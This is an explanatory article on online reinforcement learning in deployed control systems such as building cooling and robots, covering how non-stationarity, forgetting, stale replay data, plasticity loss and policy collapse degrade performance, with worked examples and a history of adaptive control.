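# Online reinforcement learning in deployed control systems: how performance degrades when conditions change, and how the damage is detected and limited

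## What does it mean for a controller to keep learning in the field?

A controller that uses online reinforcement learning keeps changing its operating rule after installation, guided by measurements and rewards from the equipment. It might operate the valves of a cooling system, the supply temperature of a heating network or the joints of a robot. Its designers hope it will adapt as parts wear and as people use a building differently. But every update alters a working controller, using data from a system that someone is depending on at the time.

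Most learning controllers have never been used in the field. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites a count by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies of buildings had tested a controller in a real building.

### The loop and its vocabulary

In a feedback loop, a sensor measures some quantity in the plant, the physical system under control. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the operator wants, and sends a command to an actuator. The actuator acts on the plant, which changes what the sensor measures next. Anything else that affects the plant, such as the weather, is a disturbance.

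Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a loop of this kind in two hotels. Chilled water runs through air-handling units, and a valve on each unit controls how much cooling the unit delivers by opening anywhere from 0 to 100%. Normally the building management system sets the valve with a proportional-integral loop, a formula based on the current temperature error and the error accumulated so far. An engineer tunes the formula once, when the building opens.

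Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a rule learned from experience. Control engineering and reinforcement learning use different words for the same parts, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, matches them: the environment is the plant, the agent is the controller, and control engineers minimise costs where learning researchers maximise rewards. The *state* describes the plant at one moment. For the hotel valves, it consists of 21 numbers, including temperatures, humidity, the valve's position and the weather, updated every five minutes. The *action* is the new valve position. The *reward* scores the result. In the hotels, discomfort, energy use above a target and large valve movements all lower it. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on the state.

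A good action now can have bad results later, so the learner cares about a discounted sum of rewards,

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The hotel agent uses γ = 0.98, which makes it look ahead about 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 steps, a little over four hours. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected sum from each state onward. Learning then amounts to estimating values from data and shifting the policy toward actions with higher estimates.

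The usual mathematical framework is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). It assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Its standard form also assumes that p and r never change, but in a plant in service at least one of them eventually does.

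A controller has to keep a plant within its limits while pursuing a goal. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions to the usual reward. The policy must maximise reward while keeping the expected discounted sum of each cost at or below a set limit. In the paper's non-stationary version, the dynamics, rewards, costs and limits may all change from one set of conditions to the next.

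As Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, the constraint limits the expected sum of costs, not the cost of each step. Suppose a step costs 1 if the room is outside its temperature band and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ = 0.99 and a limit d = 1. A policy that leaves the band on one step in a hundred meets the constraint exactly. With five-minute steps, that is about a quarter of an hour outside the band each day, which may be fine for a hotel room but would not be for a pressure vessel. Setting d to zero would in theory rule out any time outside the band, but the plant may be unable to meet that limit. In the simulated house that Liebeskind and colleagues used, a run can begin with the room already too warm, and the heat pump can only heat.

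### Frozen, retrained or learning live

A *frozen* policy keeps its parameters after deployment. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that many deployed systems should never stop learning. It lists some celebrated frozen policies, including controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that confine fusion plasma with magnets. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) notes that policies are often frozen for safety or certification, because changing the parameters can change the closed-loop behaviour that made the policy competent.

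A frozen policy still responds to its inputs, so it opens the valve further on a hot afternoon. If those inputs include recent history, it can also adapt in a stronger sense, inferring what sort of conditions it faces while its parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) studies this kind of adaptation. The hotel policy has a modest version of it, a memory of the last twenty steps.

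Under *periodic retraining*, engineers gather data from the plant, use it to train a new policy away from the plant, and then install that policy. Behdin and colleagues depict performance over the years as a sawtooth, declining until it crosses some threshold and jumping back up after each retraining. Ali and colleagues place DeepMind's chiller controller (Luo and colleagues, 2022) in this group. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller recommended setpoints for existing controllers to track and handed control back to them when it had no safe action available.

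*Updating from live data* removes the separate training campaign. The system revises its own policy from recent operating data, which it may do at every step or overnight. In the hotel system, a learner runs at two each morning. It makes up to 10,000 updates from the day's records and older ones, scores the candidate policy on held-out days and swaps it in. This is not yet online reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the agent has run only in *shadow* on 104 units, meaning that the system logs its recommendations and never sends them to the valves. The agent learns from what the old controller did, and nobody has yet seen how the building responds to the agent's choices.

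There is little direct evidence on whether controllers in buildings do better when they keep learning after deployment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes one simulated office where a trained agent saved 5–12% of heating energy under both "static" and "dynamic" deployment. Because the paper gives a single range for both, it does not show whether the extra learning saved more energy.

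### What changes, and how

A control problem is non-stationary when the reward or the plant's dynamics, disturbances or limits change over time. The source of the change determines which old data are still valid.

Wear is the obvious source of change. As dirt builds up in a cooling coil, the same valve opening delivers less cooling than it did in spring, so old records of what an action achieved become misleading. Behdin and colleagues mention an industrial robot arm that repeats one task under conditions that appear constant, while its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. A drifting sensor can produce the same symptoms in a mechanically sound plant.

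Changes in weather and load are harder to classify, because whether they count as non-stationarity depends on what the controller can observe. Liebeskind and colleagues give their learners forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine, so for those controllers a cold day is just another state of an unchanging process. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) states more generally that any process whose dynamics or rewards change is equivalent to a fixed process with a hidden part. A conference that fills a hotel, for example, changes how much cooling the rooms need, and it is hidden from the controller if no one enters the bookings into the system.

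Goals and limits change too. An operator may narrow the permitted temperature band after complaints. The valves still affect the rooms as before, so the records of how the rooms respond remain accurate, but the rewards stored with those records are out of date.

The controller's own actions can also change the plant. A policy that starts and stops a compressor many times an hour wears it out sooner, and then has to control the worn compressor. Khetarpal and colleagues call this *active* non-stationarity, in contrast to *passive* change, which would have happened whatever the controller did. Active change makes policies hard to compare, because a different policy would have left the plant in a different condition.

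Behdin and colleagues include novelty in their list of sources. The first severe heat wave may push a healthy chiller into conditions absent from the training data. The plant has not changed, but the policy lacks experience with these conditions. The performance record may look much the same as it would if the plant had changed.

Change can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a study of methods for spotting changes in data streams, gives quick equipment failure as an example of abrupt change. Scale thickening inside a heat exchanger is gradual. The heating season recurs every autumn, and lessons from last winter become useful again. Khetarpal and colleagues formally define gradual change as having a maximum speed, and abrupt change as dividing time into stretches, each with fixed dynamics.

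How a learner should treat old evidence depends on the form of change it faces. Run and Ding observe that an abrupt change calls for dropping old evidence fast, gradual drift for weighting recent evidence more heavily, and recurring conditions for keeping old evidence. A learner tuned for one of these will handle another badly, and real systems mix them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) plotted the load on three services in a commercial computing cluster and found that it could change smoothly, abruptly or with no discernible pattern.

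### Worse than what?

Suppose a learning controller heats a building for two winters, using 100 megawatt-hours in the first and 120 in the second. Judging the controller requires an estimate of what another controller would have used in the second winter. If a trusted controller would have used 125 megawatt-hours, the learner did well, but it did poorly if the trusted controller would have used only 110.

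*Degradation* here means a lasting fall in performance or safety relative to what a stated reference controller would achieve under the same conditions. The reference must be stated because it can change whether a learner counts as degraded. For example, a learner may perform worse than the policy it had on its first day but still better than the old proportional-integral loop. Theorists often use a stricter reference, the best policy for each moment, and call the accumulated shortfall dynamic regret.

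A building runs one controller at a time, so the reference figure has to be an estimate. Ali and colleagues fit a regression of daily energy use on weather, using only days when the ordinary building management system was in charge, and subtract the metered energy from the prediction. For one hotel, the regression predicted total energy use over 46 days outside its fitting data to within 0.07%. That is impressively close, but daily errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. The method also assumes that the plant hasn't changed since the fitting days. If the chiller has fouled since then, any controller would use more energy than the regression predicts, and the method would wrongly attribute the excess to the learner.

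### A worked example

A one-line plant is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let x(t) be the distance of some quantity from its setpoint at step t, and let

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t)

where u is the control input and b is the strength of the actuator, that is, how far one unit of input moves the plant. The controller applies u = −k·x, pushing back in proportion to the error, and the gain k is its whole policy. This is the smallest case of the linear system that Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use to connect the two fields. Substituting the policy into the plant gives

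x(t+1) = (1 − b·k)·x(t)

so each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk. The error dies away when that factor lies between −1 and 1, which means bk between 0 and 2. Below 1 the error shrinks without changing sign. Between 1 and 2 the controller overshoots every time, by less and less. Above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. The plant also has a safety limit: |x| must never exceed 10.

The learner starts with k = 1 on a plant with b = 1. Beside it stands a cautious baseline controller with k = 0.3. Starting both from an error of 8 gives:

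| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, k = 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline, k = 0.3 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The learner removes the entire error in one step. The baseline removes 30% of the remaining error at each step, so it needs nine steps to bring the error below a twentieth of its starting size. With a reward of −x² per step and no discounting, the learner's total reward from this start is −64 and the baseline's is about −125. No gain can give a higher total than k = 1 while b = 1.

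But the ranking depends on the reward. If the operator also penalizes effort, so that the reward becomes −x² − u², the totals change to −128 and about −137, and the best gain drops to roughly 0.62, even though the plant has not changed.

Because the baseline responds slowly, it tolerates a larger error in the assumed value of b. With k = 0.3 the loop stays stable until b reaches about 6.7, compared with 2 when k = 1.

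### Degraded is not the same as unsafe

If b stays at 1 but a run of bad updates lowers the learner's gain to 0.1, the error shrinks by a tenth per step, and an error that starts at 8 is still 4.7 after five steps. The total reward falls to about −337, far below the baseline's. The degradation is severe, but x never comes near the limit, and an operator who notices after a month has lost only a month of good performance.

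If the updates instead push the gain up to 2.5, the factor becomes −1.5. An error of 8 then becomes −12 on the next step, which violates the limit. A smaller error of 2 becomes −3, 4.5, −6.75 and then 10.1, so it violates the limit after four steps. Neither violation could have been predicted from the average reward before the bad update.

In this toy plant an unsafe gain also earns a terrible reward, but in buildings one failure can occur without the other. Ali and colleagues gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because a closed valve would then have earned reward while comfort collapsed. Liebeskind and colleagues measured the trade-off on their simulated house, recording energy in kilowatt-hours per square metre and discomfort in degree-hours outside the comfort band. Replacing even their heaviest discomfort penalty with a hard limit reduced violations but raised energy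 use by 7 to 33%, so an operator who looked only at energy use would have preferred the controllers that broke the limits more.

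## Why does continued learning sometimes make a controller worse?

An update can harm a controller even when the learning algorithm works as designed. The one-line plant, x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) with u = −k·x, shows how. Initially, k = 1 and b = 1. If the actuator then wears until b is 0.2, the old gain removes only a fifth of the error per step, so the learner correctly raises k. At k = 5, bk is 1 again and the controller removes any error in one step.

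Then a technician replaces the actuator, and b returns to 1. Every update had been correct for the plant with the old actuator, but k is still 5, so each step now multiplies the error by 1 − 5 = −4. An error of 0.1 becomes −0.4, 1.6, −6.4 and then 25.6, which is beyond the safety limit of 10.

The table compares the learner's total reward with that of a frozen copy of its first-day policy and that of the cautious baseline. Each starts from an error of 8 and receives a reward of −x² per step.

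| Plant | Learner | Frozen copy, k = 1 | Baseline, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, b = 1 | −64 (k = 1) | −64 | −125 |
| Worn, b = 0.2 | −64 (k = 5, once adapted) | −178 | −550 |
| Repaired, b = 1 | loss without limit (k = 5) | −64 | −125 |

### Harm from the change and harm from the updates

The frozen copy makes it possible to separate two kinds of harm. Let J(π, E) be the performance of policy π under conditions E. Call the saved policy π₀, the updated one π₁, and the conditions before and after the change E₀ and E₁. Then

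J(π₁, E₁) − J(π₀, E₀) = [J(π₀, E₁) − J(π₀, E₀)] + [J(π₁, E₁) − J(π₀, E₁)]

The first bracket measures how the change affected a frozen copy of the controller, and the second measures the effect of the updates. When the actuator wears, the first bracket is −178 + 64 = −114 and the second is +114, so learning recovers all the performance lost to wear. After the repair, the frozen copy is back at −64, so the updates account for the entire drop in performance.

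The test's result depends on when the engineers saved the copy. A copy from the day before the repair also has k = 5 and fails just as badly, so engineers who tested with that copy would attribute the failure to the repair. Engineers need a simulator or a closely matched second unit to run the test.

Experimenters seldom run this test. The nearest case is in the request-hedging study by Hamadanian and colleagues, where a pretrained agent did poorly on a workload far from its training data. Experiments in which the environment never changes provide the same information without the test, because the first bracket is then zero and any lasting decline must come from the updates.

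### Lag behind the change

A learner has to gather data from the new conditions before it can adjust to them, and meanwhile it runs a policy meant for the old ones. How much harm this does depends on the direction of the change. A learner still at k = 1 after b falls to 0.2 is slow but stable, while one still at k = 5 after b jumps back to 1 is dangerous.

Suppose the learner knows the right gain at the moment of the repair and halves its distance from it at every step. The gains are 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, the error multipliers are −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, and the error grows eightfold before it starts to shrink. If the learner instead closes a tenth of the remaining gap per step, the error grows about 18,000-fold. Engineers often choose small update steps out of caution, but in this case small steps make the error much larger.

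Lag appears as a drop in performance right after a change, followed by a recovery. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, saw this pattern in a simulated walking robot when they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The learners that performed best lost reward at each change and then regained it. If lag is the only problem, the recoveries do not get worse from one change to the next.

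### Catastrophic forgetting

The learner in the example had the right gain for a healthy actuator but overwrote it, because its single parameter could hold only one value. Most modern policies are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals through thousands of adjustable weights. These networks can store more than one skill, but the skills share weights, so training on today's conditions also changes what the network would do in last winter's conditions.

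*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that forgot a route it had learned on a grid of nine squares. The agent loses one point per move on its way to an exit. In one mode, the shortest route passes through the centre and scores −3. In the other, the centre holds a trap that deducts 10 points, and the best available score is −5 by a longer path. The agent can see which mode is active. A standard algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), learned the short route but lost it as soon as the trap appeared at training epoch 4,000. When the trap went away at epoch 16,000, the agent needed about 2,000 epochs to relearn the route.

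Observing the conditions was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The forgetting vanished when the experimenters replaced the networks with tables that had a separate row for each combination of square and mode, because updating one row does not change the others. In a plant, the symptom of forgetting is poor performance when familiar conditions return. A heating controller that performs poorly every October, after working well the previous March, is a likely example.

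### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It leaves the network shared but makes its important weights hard to move. While training on new conditions, the learner minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared derivative of log π(a | s) with respect to that weight. It measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities respond when the weight changes. The more a weight affected the old behaviour, the more strongly the penalty holds it near θᵢ*.

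A penalty that restrains the gain cannot make one value work well for both the worn and the repaired plant if no such value exists. In the one-parameter plant, a penalty that holds the gain at 1.9 keeps the loop stable after the repair, but only just, because each step multiplies the error by −0.9. Before the repair, that gain removes only 38% of the error per step, while a gain chosen for the worn plant alone could remove all of it.

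The original method also needs to know when one task ends and the next begins, and this information isn't available in a plant. An online version replaces F and θ* with running averages that give the newest data a weight β. A long memory, meaning a small β, protects older skills but takes longer to include new ones. Hamadanian and colleagues tried memory lengths 1/β of one, three and ten million samples on a simulated pendulum in changing wind, and no single value worked well for every wind pattern.

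They then tried one penalty setting on other robots, adding EWC to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. The results varied widely. On a hopping robot, SAC alone earned average returns of 82 to 256 across four wind patterns, and adding EWC cut them to between 25 and 33. On a reaching arm, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, SAC alone fell to between −137 and −733, while SAC with EWC stayed near −16. An engineer who tuned the penalty on one plant could not have predicted whether it would help or hurt on the next. Coursey and colleagues found in their safe continual learning benchmark that retaining earlier learning can also conflict with staying within safety limits.

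### Locally Constrained Policy Optimization

Hamadanian and colleagues proposed a method that protects the policy's outputs and lets the weights move as they may. Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO) applies when the controller can observe the changing factor, which they call the context, such as wind speed or the rate of incoming work. It stores a random sample of past states with their contexts. For each update it

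1. collects a fresh batch of experience,
2. draws stored states and keeps those whose context differs clearly from that of the fresh batch,
3. computes the change in weights that most improves reward on the fresh batch while leaving the policy's actions in the stored states nearly unchanged,
4. halves that change until the policy stays within a fixed limit on the stored states, and within a second limit on the current ones.

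LCPO limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the old and new action probabilities over the stored states to at most a constant. It never uses the stored rewards, so old records only limit how the policy changes, and the method learns which actions work from new records alone. On the grid, LCPO recovered almost instantly when the trap disappeared.

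The main test had five simulated machines, four wind patterns for each and five random seeds. LCPO had the highest average return of the eight online methods in 13 of the 20 combinations and tied for the highest in another. Its worst results were on the reaching arm, where it scored between −20 and −29. A double deep Q-network, a standard method that learns from stored experience, scored between −8 and −12 there. On recorded traffic from a production computing cluster, where the score is a delay, so lower is better, three variants of LCPO scored 1,048 to 1,076 on one workload, compared with 1,716 for A2C. LCPO also needed little memory, since 500 stored samples were enough on the wind tasks.

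The experimenters also trained policies in advance on all the wind patterns, with unlimited replays, and reported the best of four algorithms. These policies beat LCPO in 17 of the 20 combinations. This result partly supports freezing a policy, but only where a simulator can reproduce every condition the plant will operate under.

The method is of limited use in a plant because the changing factor has to be observable and independent of the controller's actions. Outdoor temperature meets both conditions, but actuator wear usually doesn't, because no sensor measures it and the controller's own movements cause some of it. The experimenters also gave every learner a grace period to explore and scored only its performance afterwards. In a live building, the occupants would experience any poor control during that period.

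### Stale data in the replay buffer

SAC and similar algorithms keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly during training. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Replay reduces the amount of new data the algorithm needs, and it helps prevent forgetting because training still includes old conditions. But wear and repairs make old records misleading, and a large buffer is slow to replace them.

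If a hotel valve produces a record every five minutes, a buffer of 100,000 records spans 347 days. Ten days after someone cleans the cooling coil, 97% of the buffer still comes from the dirty coil. The same delay affects the one-line plant if the learner estimates b by averaging over the buffer and sets k = 1/b. With 97% of the records from the worn actuator and inputs of similar size throughout, the learner estimates b at 0.22 and chooses a gain near 4.5, which is still highly unstable. The gain drops below 2 only when more than 37.5% of the records are new, which takes 130 days.

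Stale data differ from ordinary lag in that they cause the controller to keep making the same mistake even as new evidence against it arrives. Emptying the replay buffer fixes this, but the controller may then forget what it learned earlier.

The way a replay buffer fills affects performance, as does the age of its data. One method that Hamadanian and colleagues tested learns a model of the plant and trains on simulated experience, using stored real records as starting points. The simulated records accumulate in a second buffer, and over a long run more of them start from early real records than from recent ones. The method performed poorly although its model was accurate. Giving it the exact equations of the pendulum barely changed the result, from −325 to −320 on one wind pattern. Replay's performance in the request-hedging study also depended heavily on which old records the buffer kept.

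The second defect of old records is that a different policy generated them, which is a problem even when the plant has not changed. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of agents that pooled their data and found that individual members could do markedly worse than an agent trained alone. They traced the loss to the fact that each member had generated only a small share of its own training data. Because they studied groups of agents learning simultaneously, the finding applies only by analogy to a single controller learning from its own old records. It applies more closely to the hotel agent that learns in shadow, whose data all come from another controller.

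### One operating regime dominates the loss

A learner that minimises one total loss will favour whichever conditions contribute most to it. Suppose one gain is used for both the worn plant (b = 0.2) and the repaired one (b = 1), with equal data from each. If every run starts from an error of 8, the best compromise is a gain of about 1.4. In the repaired plant, each step then overshoots the target but shrinks the error by 58%.

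If disturbances in the repaired plant are small, so that runs there start from 0.5, the worn plant's squared errors dominate the total and the best compromise moves to about 1.94. Each overshoot in the repaired plant is then 94% as large as the last, and a 4% rise in b would make the loop unstable. The repaired plant's loss is more than eight times its minimum, but it makes up only 2% of the total, so a chart of overall reward would hardly show the increase.

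Neural networks that estimate values have a similar weakness, since they usually minimise squared error. If returns are a hundred times larger in winter than in spring, a 10% error in winter adds ten thousand times as much to the loss as a 10% error in spring. An operator can expose the problem by charting performance separately for each regime. Rescaling the rewards regime by regime would even out the training, but it requires identifying the regimes and would discard a real difference if large winter errors do matter more.

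### Loss of plasticity

A controller can also lose the ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents cycling through a series of Atari games became unable to learn good policies. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that a growing number of units in such agents' neural networks become inactive during training.

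Dohare and colleagues gave the fullest demonstration a year later. They started with image recognition, where the learner's behaviour cannot affect its data. They trained a network to distinguish two classes of picture, then repeated this with thousands of new pairs. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it was at best slightly better than a linear model, although the later pairs were no harder.

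Further tests with handwritten digits showed three changes inside the networks as this happened. Some units' outputs became constant, which cuts off the error signal that adjusts their incoming weights. The weights grew, which tends to slow learning. The units' outputs also became redundant, leaving the network with fewer distinct signals to build on.

The reinforcement learning experiment used the simulated robot, an "ant" with eight motorised joints that is rewarded for moving forward without driving its joints hard. Every two million steps, the friction coefficient changed to a new value drawn from between 0.02 and 2.00. The ant learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gathers a batch of data with the current policy, makes a limited update to the policy and discards the batch. Averaged over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse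 and worse.

Adam, the usual routine for setting the size of each weight change, caused part of the decline. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With standard settings, the second average responds much more slowly than the first, so a sudden large gradient produces a huge step. Matching the two speeds made the decline less severe but did not stop it. *L2 regularization*, which pulls all weights toward zero, largely stopped it, as did combining L2 with *continual backpropagation*, a method from the same study that keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with fresh random ones. However, L2 alone prevented the decline only when the pull was strong, which left the ant stuck with a mediocre gait.

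A network has lost plasticity if a new network learns more from the same recent data. Comparing the policy with a frozen copy cannot detect this loss, because the policy may be performing well on the day of the test. In another image experiment, Dohare and colleagues found that a network trained in stages beat a fresh one at first but ended 5% less accurate.

It is less clear whether loss of plasticity threatens a plant that ages slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues from theory and experiment that gradual change can preserve plasticity, and that earlier research relied on artificially abrupt changes. Dohare and colleagues had also tested slow change, using a toy prediction problem in which one input bit flipped at intervals. Error still rose over time with all six types of unit they tried, but the network had only five hidden units and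 could never represent its target exactly. The newer result is encouraging for gradual changes such as fouling and wear, but not for repairs, which are abrupt.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added sensor and actuator noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and could slow it in easier ones. Under the most difficult conditions, the main cause of failure was instability in learning the value estimates, which a remedy for plasticity loss would not have addressed.

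### Collapse when nothing has changed

Dohare and colleagues also ran the ant with constant friction for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, the ant was failing in every episode. Because the environment never changed, the updates must have caused the decline, and a copy saved at the peak would have kept walking. The researchers interpreted this as two failures, in which the network forgot a good policy and also lost the plasticity to relearn it.

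They note that researchers typically run these tasks for only three million steps, which is about when the decline began. Some of the algorithm's good reputation may therefore come from stopping early. The group had been reporting such failures since 2021, including in a 2023 workshop paper on policy collapse by Dohare, Lan and Mahmood. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) linked PPO's collapse to a loss of variety in how the network encodes what it observes, which gets worse as the policy's own changes shift the data more strongly.

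McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, extended the changing-friction test to 400 million steps, with a new friction value every 20 million steps and 15 seeds per method. They counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for four million steps. When they lowered the threshold to 4,000, more than 40% of runs collapsed with ordinary Adam and with each method that fully resets little-used units. A full reset abruptly changes a working policy. In reinforcement learning, a small disruption can grow because the altered policy collects different data, which the next update relies on.

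Their alternative moves each unit only part of the way back to a random starting point:

w ← (1 − r)·w + r·ξ

where w is a unit's incoming weights, ξ is a fresh random draw and r is larger for less useful units, up to a default of 0.015. None of the 15 runs collapsed under either threshold. Training on a larger simulated humanoid took about 6% longer. Too small an r allowed a slow decline and too large an r lowered peak performance, so the method adds a setting that somebody has to choose.

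Controllers in simulated energy systems can also collapse suddenly. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) describes a PPO controller trained on 300 repetitions of one simulated year. Its best score, about −8,900, came in year 95. Its score fell to −1.25 million two years later and to −1.40 million by year 115, before eventually recovering. A single run can't show how often such failures occur, but this one shows how little warning an operator might get. The project also kept no record of which version of the policy produced its final results, so they could have come from its best version or its last.

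A controller that acts every five minutes takes more than 28 years to reach three million steps, while a robot making 50 decisions a second takes about 17 hours. But the weights change with each update, not each step, and the hotel learner, which makes up to 10,000 updates a night, could make 3.65 million in a year.

Learning can stall even when the network is undamaged. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that some plateaus arise because a finite sample of experience becomes a poor guide to the true objective. Their remedy is to train on many more environments in parallel, which the owner of one chiller cannot do.

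### Data narrowed by the policy's own choices

A policy selects the actions applied to the plant, which determine the data the learner gets. As the policy improves, it repeats actions with high estimated value and stops testing the rest. In the one-line plant, a learner that holds the error at zero applies no input and gets no information about b. It therefore cannot detect the repair until a disturbance arrives, when its gain is already wrong. Control engineers call this a lack of excitation, and it led to sudden bursts of oscillation in earlier self-adjusting controllers.

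Narrowing can be hard to reverse where the reward has flat regions. A policy-gradient learner improves by comparing the results of nearby actions, so if they all earn the same reward, it has no direction to move in. *Zero Collapse* (2026) tested learners in a simulated auction with abrupt jumps in reward. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic method improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of training. A rate ten times lower produced no collapse in 500 epochs, but learning was also much slower, so the collapse may only have been delayed. A valve that passes no flow below a minimum opening could trap a learner in the same way.

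Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that narrowing also explains much of the ant's collapse. PPO usually explores by adding random noise of standard deviation σ to each action, and adjusts σ as it learns. For an action u drawn around a mean μ, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to μ is (u − μ)/σ². Since u − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient is about 1/σ. The curvature of the loss grows as 1/σ², so cutting σ to a tenth makes the curvature a hundred times greater.

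Near an optimum, an update of step size η on a loss with curvature λ multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, just as the controller multiplies the one-line plant's error by 1 − bk. When ηλ exceeds 2, each update overshoots by more than the last. A step size that was safe early in training can become unstable simply because the policy has stopped exploring.

To test this, Grieco and colleagues reran the changing-friction ant with 100 seeds and recorded the noise level, σ. Reward and noise collapsed together. They then forced standard PPO, without regularization, to follow the noise levels from a run with L2 regularization, and it performed about as well as the regularized version. In a separate run, they let the noise shrink as usual but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². This stabilized the updates and prevented the collapse, but it did not restore the ability to adapt. Reward stalled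 a little above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

They also compared the final policies with the noise switched off, as operators would normally run them. Continual backpropagation scored 20% below plain L2, reversing the ranking that Dohare and colleagues had reported. For PPO on this benchmark, the matched-noise run is strong evidence that L2 works mainly by maintaining exploration. Reduced exploration cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity, however, because the image networks also lost plasticity and they don't choose actions.

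In a final experiment, Grieco and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move a seven-joint robot arm to target positions, then locked the base joint and trained them further. Raising σ back to its starting value when the joint locked let the policy relearn the task within 100 iterations. On the real arm, over 50 targets, the resulting policy scored 0.045, while policies trained without the reset scored around −0.01. All the relearning took place in simulation, where large random movements were harmless, and the policies were frozen when they ran on the real arm.

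## What did earlier self-adjusting controllers reveal?

Controllers without neural networks can fail in most of these ways too. From the 1950s on, engineers built controllers that adjusted a few of their own parameters while the equipment was running. Some became unstable, and engineers could often work out exactly why because there were so few parameters.

This field, adaptive control, began with aircraft. A fast aircraft meets both thin and dense air on a single flight, so a fixed gain suits only part of it. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace the field's basic updating mechanism to a 1958 paper by Whitaker and colleagues. Engineers call the paper's method the MIT rule.

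### Model reference adaptive control

In model reference adaptive control, the designer writes down a *reference model*, a formula for how the plant ought to respond to commands. The controller compares the plant's output with the model's output, and an *update law* uses the difference to adjust the gains. Take a plant with output y and input u,

dy/dt = −a·y + b·u

where nobody knows a or b, except that b is positive. The reference model turns the operator's command r into a desired output y_m:

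dy_m/dt = −a_m·y_m + b_m·r

The controller applies u = k_r·r + k_y·y. One pair of gains, k_r* = b_m/b and k_y* = (a − a_m)/b, would make the plant respond exactly as the model does, but the designer can't calculate them without knowing a and b.

The MIT rule moves each gain in the direction that reduces the squared error e², where e = y − y_m. It can go unstable, especially when there is a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the gains. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers replaced it with update laws that came with a stability proof. For this plant the law is

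dk_r/dt = −γ·e·r and dk_y/dt = −γ·e·y

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)·[(k_r − k_r*)² + (k_y − k_y*)²]

Differentiating V and substituting the update law cancels every term that contains a gain error, leaving dV/dt = −a_m·e². V therefore never increases, so the gains stay bounded, and if the commands are bounded, the error e converges to zero.

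The proof has two gaps. The updates stop once e reaches zero, even if the gains are wrong. The proof also assumes that the plant has the form the designer wrote down, with no disturbances.

### The X-15-3 accident

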